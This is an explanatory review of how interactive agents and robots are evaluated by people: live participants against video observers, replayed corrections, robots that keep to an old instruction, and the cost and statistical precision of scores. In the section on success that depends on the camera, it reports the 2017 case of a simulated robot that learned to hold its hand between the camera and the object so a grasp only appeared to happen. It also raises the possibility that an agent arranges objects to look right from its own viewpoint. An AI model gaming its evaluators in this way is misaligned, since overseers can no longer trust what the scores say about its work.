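Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Vid2Real HRI*, compared what people thought while watching a robot with what other people did when they met it. The four-legged robot walks up to a building's entrance and needs somebody to press the button that opens the door. In the plainest version it waits in silence, and in the most sociable it turns its head towards the person, asks for help and looks back at the door.

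The team filmed four versions from the point of view of someone walking past, and 385 people watched all four online. Another 26 people then met the robot at the same entrance, 13 for each of the two versions described above. They weren't asked to help and could do whatever felt natural. Both groups rated the robot's social intelligence on the same questionnaire.

| | Waits in silence | Turns and asks |
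|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence, online (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| Social intelligence, live (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.95 |
| "I would have responded like the person in the video", paraphrased (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 4.38 |
| People who opened the door, live | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

Ratings of social intelligence moved in the same direction and by similar amounts in the live and online studies. But the live difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and Hauser and colleagues may be too confident in taking it as support for the sample size of 22 they had calculated from the online results. Everyone online saw every version, so the calculation could ignore that some people rate all robots more generously than other people do. In the live study, each person saw only one version, so those differences added noise. Based on the spread of the online ratings, a live study would need about 60 people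 to give the team its intended 95% chance of detecting the difference.

Watching was a poorer guide to what people would do. Hauser and colleagues treat the third row as a measure of willingness to help, and by that measure viewers leaned towards helping even the silent robot, with an average above the midpoint of 3. At the real door, only one person in 13 helped it. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because agreement with a statement is not a probability. The online group was also much older, at 39 on average compared with 21. Even so, viewers who are asked what they would do have already seen the robot's problem in the film, while a person walking past may not realise that the robot needs help.

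People who take part can also see less than people who watch a recording. Some of the live participants heard the robot's request but missed its head movement, whereas the camera in the online study pointed at the robot. A person who is walking, talking or holding out a hand can't give full attention to judging and can't rewind. If a participant and an observer disagree about whether a robot signalled before it moved, the observer may well be right.

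### Participants and observers of one robot

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAct*, asked both participants and observers about a humanoid robot that talks, gestures and sometimes acts unprompted. It might, for example, remind someone who is leaving about a bag. They compared the full system with a simpler version that only reacts to what the person says and does.

| | Observers | Participants |
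|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 150, through an online platform | 10 volunteers |
| What they judged | Pairs of 60-second videos | Their own 5-minute sessions |
| How they judged | Picked the better video and scored its lead from 0 to 2 | Rated each session from 1 to 5 |
| Natural movement | No significant difference (0.19 and 0.18) | No significant difference |
| Taking the initiative | Full system higher (0.42 and −0.22) | Full system higher |
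| Sense of a social presence | Full system higher (0.37 and 0.05) | Full system higher |
| Promptness of responses | Not asked | No significant difference |
| Comfort | Not asked | Full system higher |
| Willingness to interact again | Not asked | Full system higher |

Observers and participants reached the same conclusion on all three qualities that both groups judged. They also agreed on where the two systems didn't differ, which makes it less likely that everyone simply gave the more elaborate robot higher marks.

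Part of the agreement probably comes from the instructions. Both groups received the same list of good and poor behaviour, and its examples of good initiative include greeting people first and actively interrupting or guiding them. The researchers built the full system to do those things, so anyone who follows the list will give it a high mark for initiative, whether they took part or watched a recording.

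Participants and observers also judged different episodes, because Zhang and colleagues did not record the participants' sessions. If observers had disagreed with participants, nobody could have told whether the cause was taking part, the length of the episode or the robot's behaviour on that occasion. The 20 pairs of live sessions that the team analysed came from only ten people, so a participant who loved the robot probably contributed two favourable pairs.

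Taking part might matter most for the questions that only participants answered. In one scenario, the robot tells a story, notices that the listener is looking at a phone and tells them to put it away. An observer can credit the robot with initiative for an interruption that the listener might find rude. Participants rated the full system as more comfortable overall, so irritation can't have dominated their sessions. But each participant met only two of the five scenarios, and the average could hide some annoyance with the storyteller. Asking observers how comfortable the person in the video seemed would have shown whether they can detect such annoyance.

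### When the partner and the score disagree

In a cooperative game, researchers can compare the team's score with what the human partner thought. Siu and colleagues did this in 2021 with Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. People played with two AI partners, one that followed written rules and one that had learned by trial and error. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the partner that followed rules.

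The two agents tied on score, but score alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a partner, since a person who dislikes playing with an agent may stop. The same could happen with robots in a home. If two robots each bring the right object eight times out of ten, but one keeps stopping in the doorway while its owner waits to get past, she will prefer the other one.

This doesn't show that participants and observers disagree, because spectators might have preferred the same Hanabi partner. Observers can care about more than success, as RoboArena's evaluators did. But a spectator who can see everyone's cards might judge the partner too kindly, because a hint that baffles the player who receives it may make sense to her.

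### Which judgments survive the change of seat?

Participants and observers should agree most when both can see everything they need to make the judgment. The robot trials fit this. The speed of an approach looked much the same live and on video, and participants and observers agreed that the full ProAct system moved no more naturally than the simpler one. Judgments about whether a cup is upright on the table should carry over at least as well, though none of these studies tested this.

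It is less certain whether taking part changes judgments of comfort. Viewers could tell which approach would bother a seated person most, perhaps because most people can easily imagine a robot coming straight at them. To judge a longer exchange, viewers would also have to imagine waiting for answers, repeating themselves and being interrupted, and no study here compares participants' and viewers' judgments of that. Taking part more clearly changes how people behave around a robot, as the unusual request and the door show. Evaluators who need to know how much space people will leave or whether they will help should watch people who are there with the robot.

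Whether a fuzzy request succeeded also depends on what the speaker meant, which observers don't know. When the Playhouse solver lifted a keyboard instead of the toy aeroplane that the setter had in mind, the researchers counted a success, but the setter might have clicked "failure". Neither verdict is a mistake, because the observer judges whether the agent did what was said, while the participant can also judge whether she got what she wanted. The participant's verdict is more useful for an agent that should ask when a request is unclear.

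Researchers could directly measure how taking part affects a setter's verdict. They would record live sessions, collect each setter's verdicts as usual, and have observers judge the same episodes. Some weeks later, the setters would judge their own episodes again from the recordings. If a setter now agrees with the observers, taking part probably influenced her first verdict. If she repeats her first verdict, she may be relying on her memory of what she meant, which the researchers could check by telling some of the observers what she meant. DeepMind's team already stores interactions between people and agents with the setters' verdicts attached, so it could run the observers' half of this experiment without new live sessions.

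## Which failures does a recording leave out?

A judge can mark an agent down for ignoring a correction only if somebody corrected it. If someone did so during a live episode, the recording includes both the correction and the agent's response. An observer watching it weeks later can still see the agent carry on with the wrong cup after the setter typed "no, the blue one".

Other recordings can't contain this failure. Either the agent worked alone and nobody spoke to it after the opening instruction, or researchers replayed a partner who had been talking to a different agent. The failure is missing because nobody could react to this particular agent, not because the episode was recorded.

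In some of DeepMind's recordings, a second person takes over the avatar when the agent is failing. These recordings typically show both the agent's mistakes and the corrections, according to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A rater could use them to check whether the agent repeats a mistake after regaining control. They are less useful for checking whether the agent follows verbal corrections, because the second person steers the avatar instead of telling the agent what to change.

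### Replaying "no, the other one"

In a hypothetical interaction, a table holds a red cup and an orange cup. A person says "bring the red cup", the agent reaches for the orange one, and the person says "no, the other one". The agent switches cups and succeeds.

Researchers then replay the person's side of this episode with a new agent, which reaches for the red cup straight away. The agent still hears the recorded "no, the other one". If it obeys, it puts down the right cup and brings the wrong one, so it can succeed only by ignoring the correction.

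In an invented comparison, success means bringing the red cup, and agents A and B both reach for it first in 70% of episodes. A always obeys corrections and B never does.

| | Live person | Replay of "no, the other one" | Silent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (obeys) | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| Agent B (ignores) | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The live person corrects the agent only when it reaches for the orange cup, so A always ends with the red one. On replay, the correction comes every time, so A succeeds only when it reaches for the orange cup first. The replay therefore ranks the agents in the wrong order. If the partner falls silent, as the setter does after the takeover point in the Standardised Test Suite (STS), there are no misleading corrections, but A and B tie.

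The effect of replaying a correction also depends on its wording. "No, the red one" would do little harm because it still describes the right cup, but "the other one", "left a bit" and "put that back" make sense only in relation to what the original agent was doing.

To state this generally, let *u*ₜ be what the person says or does at step *t*, and *a*ₜ what the agent does. Leaving out chance in the physics, an episode with a live person has the probability

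∏ₜ *h*(*u*ₜ | earlier *u*, earlier *a*) × π(*a*ₜ | *u* so far, earlier *a*)

where *h* describes how the person behaves and π how the agent behaves. With a replayed person, the probability is

*D*(*u*) × ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *u* so far, earlier *a*)

where *D*(*u*) is the share of recordings in which the person did exactly *u*. In both cases, the agent's score is the total probability of all the episodes that succeed.

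The agent's part is the same in both formulas, but the person's part differs because *h* depends on what the agent has done and *D*(*u*) does not. Barring coincidence, the two scores match in only two cases. The first is when the person would have behaved the same way whatever the agent did, given enough recordings of similar people in similar rooms. The second is when the person's reactions don't affect success, such as when she says "thank you" at the end.

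Replaying an agent's own sessions doesn't solve the problem. In A's live sessions, the person corrects it 30% of the time. On replay, A's first choice no longer lines up with the correction, because A chooses partly at random. It succeeds if it picks red and hears nothing, or picks orange and hears the correction:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

The same agent, with the same requests from the same people, scored 100% live.

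### What a judge needs to see

Each type of interaction failure needs a different kind of episode to reveal it. The last column covers whether researchers could produce the necessary events with a fixed script instead of a live person.

| Failure | What the episode must contain | Would a script do? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a correction | A mistake, an objection to that mistake, and time to respond | Only if software can detect the mistake |
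| Not stopping | A command to stop in mid-movement, and footage of what follows | Yes |
| Never asking when unsure | A request with two plausible readings, and a judge who knows both | Yes, for the question; answering it is harder |
| Repeating a repaired mistake | A correction, then another chance to make the same mistake | Only if software can detect the mistake |
| Bad timing | Something to interrupt or wait for, and a record of when each side acted | Partly |
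| Failing a handover | A hand that reaches, takes hold and adjusts to the agent | Hardly |
| Serving the first instruction after the goal has changed | A new goal before the agent has finished with the old one | Yes |

One repeated mistake is little evidence of whether an agent learned from a correction. An agent that picks the wrong cup 30% of the time will keep picking it at the same rate if the correction had no effect. To show that the agent learned, researchers have to compare its error rates with and without an earlier correction.

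A changed goal is easier to script than a correction because the person's words depend less on what the robot has done. "Bring me the banana instead" makes sense unless the robot has already delivered the apple, so researchers can write it in advance. Recent robot experiments change the instruction at a chosen step and record what happens. None of the experiments described below includes a person objecting to a mistake, so they are good evidence about changed goals but only indirect evidence about corrections.

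### Robots that finish the old task

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, tested two publicly released models, π0 and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into short bursts of movement. In one simulated task, an arm controlled by π0.5 was reaching for alphabet soup to put in a basket when the target in the instruction changed to salad dressing. When the change came at step 8, the robot followed the new instruction in 7 of 10 trials. When it came at step 16, the robot followed the new instruction once and still put the soup in the basket in seven trials.

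In another scene, the instruction switched from one bowl to an identical bowl in a different place. The two models followed all 80 switches made at the start of the episode, but only 2 of 80 made 15 steps later. At that point, the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps from closing on the first bowl, so the robot could still physically have changed course. In 72% of π0.5's trials with a switch after this point, the robot completed the old task, and in another 27% it froze.

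The robots had the skill to do the new task. When a script moved the arm back to its starting position before the model continued, π0.5 succeeded 90% of the time and π0 84%.

The training data is probably the cause. Each demonstration has a single instruction, and once the arm is heading for a particular bowl, the images alone show which task is under way. A model can then predict the demonstrator's next movement without using the instruction. Li and colleagues prove that a model that doesn't use the instruction from this point on has the same training loss as one that does. They also found that a simple classifier could identify the task from the models' image features alone with at least 96% accuracy by step 10, about when new instructions stopped working. Changing only the destination worked for longer, and π0.5 followed every such switch up to step 40. Where the bowl will go can't be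 seen from the arm's approach, which only shows which bowl it will pick up.

The proof is about training, but much the same reasoning applies to tests in which the instruction never changes. As long as the agent starts towards the right object, a model that no longer uses the instruction can move just as one that still does would. Raters could watch thousands of these recordings without being able to tell the two models apart.

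*DeRail* (2026) covers five models, all of which could do each task on its own. The table gives the percentage of simulated trials in which the robot completed the second task, grouped by when the instruction changed.

| Model | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| π0 | 72 | 32 | 30 | 13 |
| π0.5 | 90 | 73 | 52 | 34 |
| Fast-WAM | 82 | 57 | 33 | 20 |
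| LingBot-VA | 94 | 82 | 68 | 59 |

On a second set of tasks, no model succeeded more than 1% of the time when the switch came latest. The rates differed between changing the object and changing the destination, so they depend heavily on which pairs of tasks the researchers choose and aren't a general rate of obedience.

The same problem occurred on a physical arm controlled by the model π0. The arm was picking up one of two coloured blocks when the instruction switched to the other block. It followed the new instruction in 14 of 40 trials when the switch came at step 20, and in 8 of 40 when it came at step 30. The researchers then had the software compare the movements π0 generated under the new instruction with those it generated under competing ones, such as the old instruction, and exaggerate the difference. Success rose to 28 and 24 out of 40, respectively. The new instruction was evidently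 affecting π0's movements, but often too weakly to redirect the arm.

An earlier paper, *SwitchVLA* (2025), introduced a model trained to back out of a movement when the task changed, and reported better results than existing models in simulation and on real robots.

Researchers can catch some of these failures to follow instructions without changing the instruction partway through an episode. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a test that keeps the scene the same but asks for a different object from the start. If a scene and its usual instruction suggest the same behaviour, success doesn't show that the robot followed the instruction. Li and colleagues asked π0.5 for the soup from the first step in a scene where the usual instruction was to fetch the salad dressing, and it fetched the soup in only 1 of 10 trials. An ordinary test with recorded episodes can include this check because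 it doesn't need a live partner.

A new instruction can add to the old one, revise it or retract it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a test for agents that use websites, separates these three cases. If a person asks for an apple and then adds "and a banana", the agent should still bring the apple. A test with only revisions would reward an agent that drops its current task whenever anybody speaks.

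### Stopping and choosing the moment

*DeRail* also includes the closest thing to a test of the word "stop". The researchers trained a model on the instruction "remain still", then gave it that instruction partway through a task. The model often kept moving, and it tended to grasp an object if the gripper was already close to one.

An emergency switch would have stopped the arm, but a person across the room may only be able to tell it to stop. Researchers can easily add this command to a recorded test because it can be given even when the robot hasn't made a mistake. They could give it at random moments and have raters, or the robot's motion sensors, measure how far the arm travels afterwards.

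Stopping immediately isn't always right, since a robot holding a full glass could drop it. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, labelled each skill of a humanoid robot by when a new instruction may interrupt it: at once, at the next safe point, or only after the skill is complete. They ran 125 trials in which a new request arrived at different points in a sequence of household tasks. Their system interrupted at the correct moment every time, while none of the three alternatives averaged more than 52%.

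The comparison favors the system, because the system uses the same labels that define the correct moment and the alternatives do not. It shows that a robot can follow such rules reliably, but not whether people would agree with the labels. Participants would be good people to ask, because they know how long the wait felt.

An agent can also get the order of events wrong after an interruption. In *IHBench* (2026), when a caller cuts in to say that an address was for work, not home, the voice agent must stop talking, recognise the correction, use it, avoid repeating what the caller has already heard, and resume the conversation at the right step. If the agent fails at only one of these, a single success label won't show which.

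In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) score some of these stages separately. Their agents move through simulated buildings to a series of targets, receive an urgent extra task, and then return to the original series. In one comparison, the agent with the higher overall score was worse at resuming. Their own agent reached 51.7% of all its targets and a rival reached 49.6%, but on the first target after returning to the original series, their agent's success rate was 49.0% and the rival's was 56.1%.

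Even this test leaves a good deal out. Interruptions come only between targets, so no agent has to abandon a movement. When the agent returns to the original series, it receives its next instruction again, so it never has to remember what it was doing. A person who interrupts a robot laying the table probably expects it to resume without a reminder.

### Asking, and doubting the answer

Researchers need both unclear and clear requests to test whether an agent asks for clarification when it should. If every request were unclear, an agent that always asks would get full marks.

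The text-only part of *CIRRA* has both. Each of its 120 episodes freezes a household scene when a new request arrives, and the system must choose whether to fit the request into its current plan, leave it for later, stop what it is doing to handle it, or ask a question. Asking is the right choice in 21 episodes. Many episodes come in pairs with almost the same wording but a robot in a different situation, so a system that uses only the words must get one of each pair wrong. Zhang and colleagues' system chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a language model that chose directly. Most of its errors were unnecessary or misplaced questions, which are safer than wrong actions but would become tiresome.

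A frozen scene can show that an agent would ask a question, but somebody has to answer before we can see whether the agent uses the answer well. A replayed setter can't answer, as DeepMind's team acknowledges. A model can play the user instead of a person, as in *HODAgent* (2026). *SIMA 2* mentions that its game-playing agent can ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, but the paper's quantitative analysis is about completing tasks in the game.

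So far, a good agent has been one that follows corrections, but the people giving them can be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent in a text-based household by giving it a true or false statement about where an object is. Each of 162 situations has a true and a false version of the statement, each written in three tones (neutral, doubtful and authoritative), for a total of 972 statements. The agent can accept the statement, reject it, look for itself, or ask the speaker.

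It chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the statement is true, and let a wrong decision cost 1. Then

cost of accepting = 1 − *p*

cost of rejecting = *p*

In one episode, the agent needs a saltshaker and hears that it is in a cabinet. It has no information about whether this is true, so *p* is 0.5, and accepting or rejecting the statement would each carry a penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the agent looks. It finds only a glass bottle and a plate, so it rejects the statement. If it had been 95% sure the speaker was right, the penalty for accepting would have been only 0.05, and it would have accepted the statement without looking.

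Cheng and colleagues' experiment shows a weakness of success labels. Every method they compared eventually completed every task, even though some differed in how much they checked and asked, so a judge who saw only the outcomes would have rated them equal. The experiment used simulated speakers and no human participants, so it doesn't show how a person would feel about a robot that checks up on her.

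It also complicates the scoring of live episodes. A setter who wrongly insists that the saltshaker is in the cabinet may mark the agent down for looking elsewhere, while an observer who can see the whole kitchen may well judge that the agent was right. Evaluators who count ignored corrections should also record whether each correction was right.

### Success that depends on the camera

Some failures escape a recording even though nobody needed to react to them. The judge simply can't see them from where the camera is.

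The best-known example is from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, according to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences*.

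Training rewarded the robot for whatever the judges approved of, and they approved of something that looked like a grasp, so the result doesn't imply that the robot was trying to deceive anyone. An agent that has never trained on human judgments is less likely to end up in a position that merely looks like a grasp, though it could by accident.

A similar risk exists in the Playhouse, where the raters whose judgments were used to improve the agent watched videos from the solver's point of view. From there, a ball a metre in front of a box can look as if it is touching the box. The agent could therefore have learned to arrange objects so that they looked right from its own position. But it also did better with live setters, who see the room through a different avatar and can walk around it, so such arrangements can't explain much of its improvement unless they also misled the setters.

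Even without a live evaluator, a second camera would expose the hand hovering in front of the object, and in a simulator a program can check whether the two are touching. A live evaluator who stands in one place can be fooled as easily as someone watching a recording, but if she becomes suspicious, she can step to the side or ask the robot to lift the object higher.

### Live sessions can miss them too

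A live partner can correct the agent but may not do so. In DeepMind's live evaluations, a setter who sees the agent take the wrong cup can object, or can mark the attempt as a failure and ask for something else. If every setter marks the failure and moves on, the live episodes will show no more about how the agent responds to correction than videos of it working alone.

Failures on rare commands are especially easy to miss. Suppose setters tell an agent to stop in one episode out of 200. An evaluation with 2,200 episodes would then contain about 11 such commands. An agent that ignores almost a quarter of commands to stop would still obey all 11 about 5% of the time, so an agent that obeyed all 11 might still have that failure rate.

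Setters tend to go easier on weak agents, which also leaves fewer mistakes to correct. Very good agents make few mistakes anyway, so an agent that succeeds at 99% of requests might be very bad at taking correction without many people finding out.

This objection is fair against ordinary live evaluation, in which people do as they like, but weaker against a live evaluation designed to produce corrections. Researchers could show the setter a message at a random moment, such as "change your mind now" or "tell the agent to stop", and let her choose the words. Unlike a replayed setter, she could see what the agent was doing and say something that fitted. Mistakes are harder to arrange, but researchers could ask setters to object to every one they notice before marking the attempt. This would make the interaction somewhat less natural, because people outside the experiment often let small mistakes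 pass. But every agent would get enough corrections to be scored on them, and observers could rate the recordings afterwards.

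## What does each protocol cost, and can its result be repeated?

Asking live setters to object to every mistake would lengthen sessions that already take a lot of people's time. DeepMind's 2022 live evaluation took about 183 hours of play per agent, so one person working full time would need nearly five weeks to test one agent.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that testing an agent on the Standardised Test Suite (STS) is over six times faster in human hours, taking 31 hours or less. The team could also test 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25% fewer annotators, or about seven times as many agents per annotator.

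The team explains the saving by the speed of rating, but the totals suggest that most of it came from collecting fewer verdicts. Live setters gave about 7,700 verdicts per agent, one every 86 seconds. STS raters judged 1,600 continuations, and 31 hours allows 69 seconds for each. At the live rate, 1,600 verdicts would have taken only 38 hours. (If several raters judged each continuation, a single rating took less than 69 seconds and the speed of rating matters more than this suggests.)

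Live evaluation took even more labour per verdict in 2020. Each of the 27,895 live episodes in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* needed a person to play the setter and then a rater to judge the recording.

### Costs before the first verdict

The STS also requires work that doesn't depend on how many agents researchers test. Somebody has to choose the scenarios, and engineers have to build and maintain the software that restores the simulated house to an exact moment. The team calls choosing the scenarios a fixed cost, since it has to be repeated only when the team wants a new version.

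Whether this is worthwhile depends on the number of agents. Suppose the set-up takes 3,000 hours (an invented figure). The STS saves about 152 hours per agent, so it breaks even after

3,000 / (183 − 31) ≈ 20 agents.

DeepMind's team tested more than 500 agents. Evaluating 500 agents live, at 183 hours each, would have taken about 46 working years, compared with fewer than eight for the STS ratings. A laboratory comparing three agents would do better to test them live.

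DeepMind also had recordings of people playing together, which it had made to train its agents. A laboratory without such recordings would have to make them first.

### A contest that went over budget

Shah and colleagues expected to pay about $100 per submission for judging BASALT in 2021. Because they considered this expensive, they planned to hire judges only once, at the end. Until then, a public leaderboard would rely on volunteers and on the teams, who would have to compare other teams' agents whenever they submitted a new one.

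The 2022 contest spent $14,849 on judging 17 agents, or about $873 each. Part of that cost arose because the organisers overestimated how long the work would take. According to Milani and colleagues, they expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, which would have been $15 an hour. Workers took about five minutes, so they earned nearly $44 an hour. Paying $15 an hour for the time they spent would have cut the bill to roughly $4,000, or $235 per agent, though it might have attracted less careful workers.

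The contest received 504 submissions. Judging all of them at $873 each would have cost about $440,000, so organisers need a cheaper way to decide which agents people will judge.

Ranking similar agents also takes more comparisons. Judges called 44% of animal pen comparisons a draw, and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* says that the organisers collected extra answers for that task and the house task as a result. Of the 914 answers about pens, 510 named a winner, compared with 521 of the 722 about caves.

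The table compares the human labour in the three evaluations, excluding researchers' time, such as the hours BASALT's organisers spent reading written justifications.

| | Live setters, 2022 | STS | BASALT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per agent | about 7,700 | 1,600 | about 360 |
| Human hours per agent | 183 | 31 or less | 16 |
| Time per verdict | 86 seconds | 69 seconds or less | about 5 minutes |

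BASALT's judgments take longer because judges watch two videos and fill in a long form, but each comparison counts towards two agents. Someone who adds one new agent to the published results loses this saving, because the old agents already have ratings. At 2022 prices, 360 comparisons for a new agent would cost about $1,750, which is twice the original cost per agent but much less than judging all 18 from scratch.

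### Robots need an attendant either way

Recordings save less labour with physical robots than with simulated ones. A simulator can run unattended and produce large batches of episodes faster than real time. But with a robot arm, somebody has to set out the objects, stand by in case the arm hits something, and put everything back. This is why RoboColosseum needed up to 30 full-time operators.

Since the operator is already there, a live verdict may take only a few extra seconds. Having a rater watch the video takes another person's time, but it can be worthwhile if researchers want several opinions on each episode or expect to show the same video beside those of later robots.

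Testing fewer agents on each task saves more. RoboArena's paired comparisons took 1,224 runs, less than a third of the 4,284 needed to test all seven agents on every task, and gave a similar ranking.

### How precise is a score?

Cheap verdicts aren't a bargain if they add little precision, and repeated attempts at one scenario add less than they seem to. For *N* ratings, with *m* attempts at each scenario and a success rate *p*, the standard error is

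√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *N* × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) ).

Here ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. It is 0 if every scenario is equally hard for the agent, and 1 if the agent always passes some scenarios and always fails the rest.

Take an agent that succeeds in 60% of 1,600 continuations. If they were all independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,600) = 1.2 percentage points.

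Now suppose the ratings come from 160 scenarios with ten attempts at each, as in the STS. An assumed ρ of 0.5 means that the agent's success rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 35 points. The last bracket then becomes 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the standard error rises to 2.9 points.

The table shows other ways of arranging the test, with the same assumption.

| Scenarios | Attempts at each | Total ratings | Standard error (points) |
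|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 | 1,600 | 2.9 |
| 160 | 100 | 16,000 | 2.8 |
| 320 | 5 | 1,600 | 2.1 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 1.2 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings on the same scenarios barely helps, but doubling the number of scenarios helps a good deal without adding to the raters' work. Doubling does require finding another 160 scenarios.

The 2.9-point figure applies to claims about how the agent would do on new scenarios of the same kind. If researchers only want to know what would happen on the same 160 scenarios, the choice of scenarios no longer matters and only the luck of each attempt does. The standard error is then

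√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) / 1,600) = 0.9 points.

An STS score can therefore be very repeatable but much less precise as a measure of how the agent handles other requests. In this example, the team's published error bars would be slightly too wide for a repeat of the suite and less than half the width needed for new scenarios.

### When a few judges give most of the verdicts

The same formula applies to judges, with verdicts from one person in place of attempts at one scenario. Suppose 50 live setters (an invented number) share 7,700 verdicts equally, and their pass rates have a standard deviation of seven points because some are stricter than others. This makes ρ only 0.02, but each setter gives 154 verdicts, so the standard error roughly doubles, from 0.6 to 1.1 points. With ten setters, it would be 2.3 points for the same hours of play.

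In BASALT 2022, around ten of the 65 workers gave more than 100 answers each, so they supplied at least a third of the total. TrueSkill's uncertainties shrink with every answer, whether it comes from a new worker or from one who has already given 200. They are therefore probably too small for predicting how a new group of workers would answer. An analyst could allow for this by repeatedly drawing 65 workers at random from the original 65, with replacement, and recalculating the ranking each time.

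Live evaluation has one statistical advantage because setters keep inventing new requests. With 50 setters and the assumptions above, about 320 live verdicts, or around eight hours of play, would match the 2.9-point standard error of 1,600 STS ratings. This calculation overstates the advantage, because requests made in the same episode share a room and any mess the agent has left in it. More verdicts also don't remove the bias from setters giving weaker agents easier requests.

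### Why the same scenarios help

Researchers usually want to know which of two agents is better, so it helps to give both the same scenarios. An unusually hard scenario then lowers both scores and affects the gap between them less than if only one agent had faced it.

Suppose agents A and B both succeed about 60% of the time on 160 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The squared standard error of each score is about 8.25, of which 7.5 comes from the choice of scenarios and 0.75 from luck in the attempts. If A and B faced separate sets of scenarios, the standard error of the gap between them would be

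√(2 × 8.25) = 4.1 points.

If they face the same set, and their success rates on individual scenarios have a correlation of 0.8, most of the first part cancels:

√(2 × 7.5 × (1 − 0.8) + 2 × 0.75) = 2.1 points.

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so a five-point lead would be well within the eight-point margin for separate scenarios but outside the four-point margin for shared ones. Sharing scenarios helps only to the extent that the same ones are difficult for both agents. Analysts also have to calculate the gap scenario by scenario, because comparing two separate error bars loses this benefit.

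### How far raters agree

None of these calculations accounts for rater error. In 2020, DeepMind's team collected several verdicts on some episodes and treated the majority verdict as correct, counting ties as failures. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that 87.56% of individual verdicts on human solvers matched the majority. The figure was 91.88% for human setters, whom raters judged on whether their request suited the prompt and the room.

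These figures overstate how often raters agree with each other, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Three people tossing coins would each match the majority 75% of the time. If three raters judged each episode, which is a guess, then 87.56% agreement with the majority would mean that any two raters agreed about 75% of the time.

Plain accuracy can also mislead when most episodes are successes. Raters passed 93.27% of the human episodes in which the solver followed an instruction, so someone who clicked "success" every time would be right just as often. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging accuracy on successes and on failures, which gives such a rater 50%. Additional human ratings in 2020 had a balanced accuracy of 90.24%. In 2022, STS raters came close to 90% on reference episodes with known labels.

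*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* concludes that rating errors add little variance. That may be true, but the errors also shift the scores, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct the shift. The table shows three pairs of error rates that each give a balanced accuracy of 90%.

| Successes that raters recognise | Failures that raters recognise | Score for a true 60% | Score for a true 80% |
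|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 58% | 74% |
| 82% | 98% | 50% | 66% |
| 98% | 82% | 66% | 82% |

In each row, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. The ranking stays correct as long as raters make the same errors with every agent, but strict raters give scores 16 points lower than lenient raters do. Researchers who publish success rates should therefore report raters' accuracy on successes and on failures separately.

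### A hundred human failures

The full breakdown of the 100 failed human attempts that DeepMind's team reviewed shows which of the raters' errors a second opinion could correct.

| Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25 |
| Player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player ran out of time | 13 |
| Player could not control the avatar | 2 |
| Rater applied a very strict standard | 15 |
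| Attempt or answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| Rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

A second rater would probably catch most of the 11 plain mistakes. The 30 strict or ambiguous cases are harder to settle. Some raters failed a player for typing an unnecessary message, and others disagreed with the player about whether something was pink. A majority vote would produce a verdict, but it might only reflect a standard that most raters share and the person who made the request does not.

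The review was also limited to attempts that raters had marked as failures. It could raise the human score by finding successes among them, but it could not lower the score by finding failures that raters had wrongly passed.

### What can be done again

Shah and colleagues accept that human evaluation can't replicate a score exactly, since different judges won't give identical verdicts on the same videos. They aim instead for reproducibility, meaning that a repeat of the evaluation gives similar and consistent results.

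With recordings, researchers can repeat one part of the evaluation and hold the rest fixed. If new raters watch the same videos and the score changes, the change comes from the raters. In a simulator, researchers can also run the same agent through the same scenarios again to see how much of the result depends on chance.

Nobody can repeat a live session exactly. A setter who returns to the same room already knows the agent, and will probably phrase the request differently or react sooner. Her standards may also have drifted. But researchers can re-rate a live session if the software recorded it, as DeepMind's did in 2020. An auditor can use the recording to check whether the agent brought the right cup, but not what the setter would have said if it had brought another one. If researchers keep only the setter's clicks, the auditor has nothing to check them against.

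The standards of people who rate recordings can also shift over time, but this is easier to detect than in live evaluation. DeepMind's team mixed its reference episodes at random among the ordinary ones, so a drop in raters' accuracy on them would show that standards had fallen. The equivalent check in live evaluation is to retest an old agent, which takes hours of play each time.

### Repeatable by whom?

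BASALT's organisers published the 2022 videos, the judges' answers and the software for collecting more. They also released the 417 answers they had rejected, with a list of the anonymised workers who gave them, so others can restore those answers and see whether the ranking changes. To check the agents, the organisers retrained the finalists' submissions from their code for up to four days, with at most ten hours of human feedback.

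DeepMind never released the STS, and its raters worked on platforms tied to the company's internal systems. The team could repeat its own tests hundreds of times, but nobody outside the company could check the 0.81 correlation with live scores or whether another group of raters would agree with the first. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* offers the design for others to use in building similar tests.

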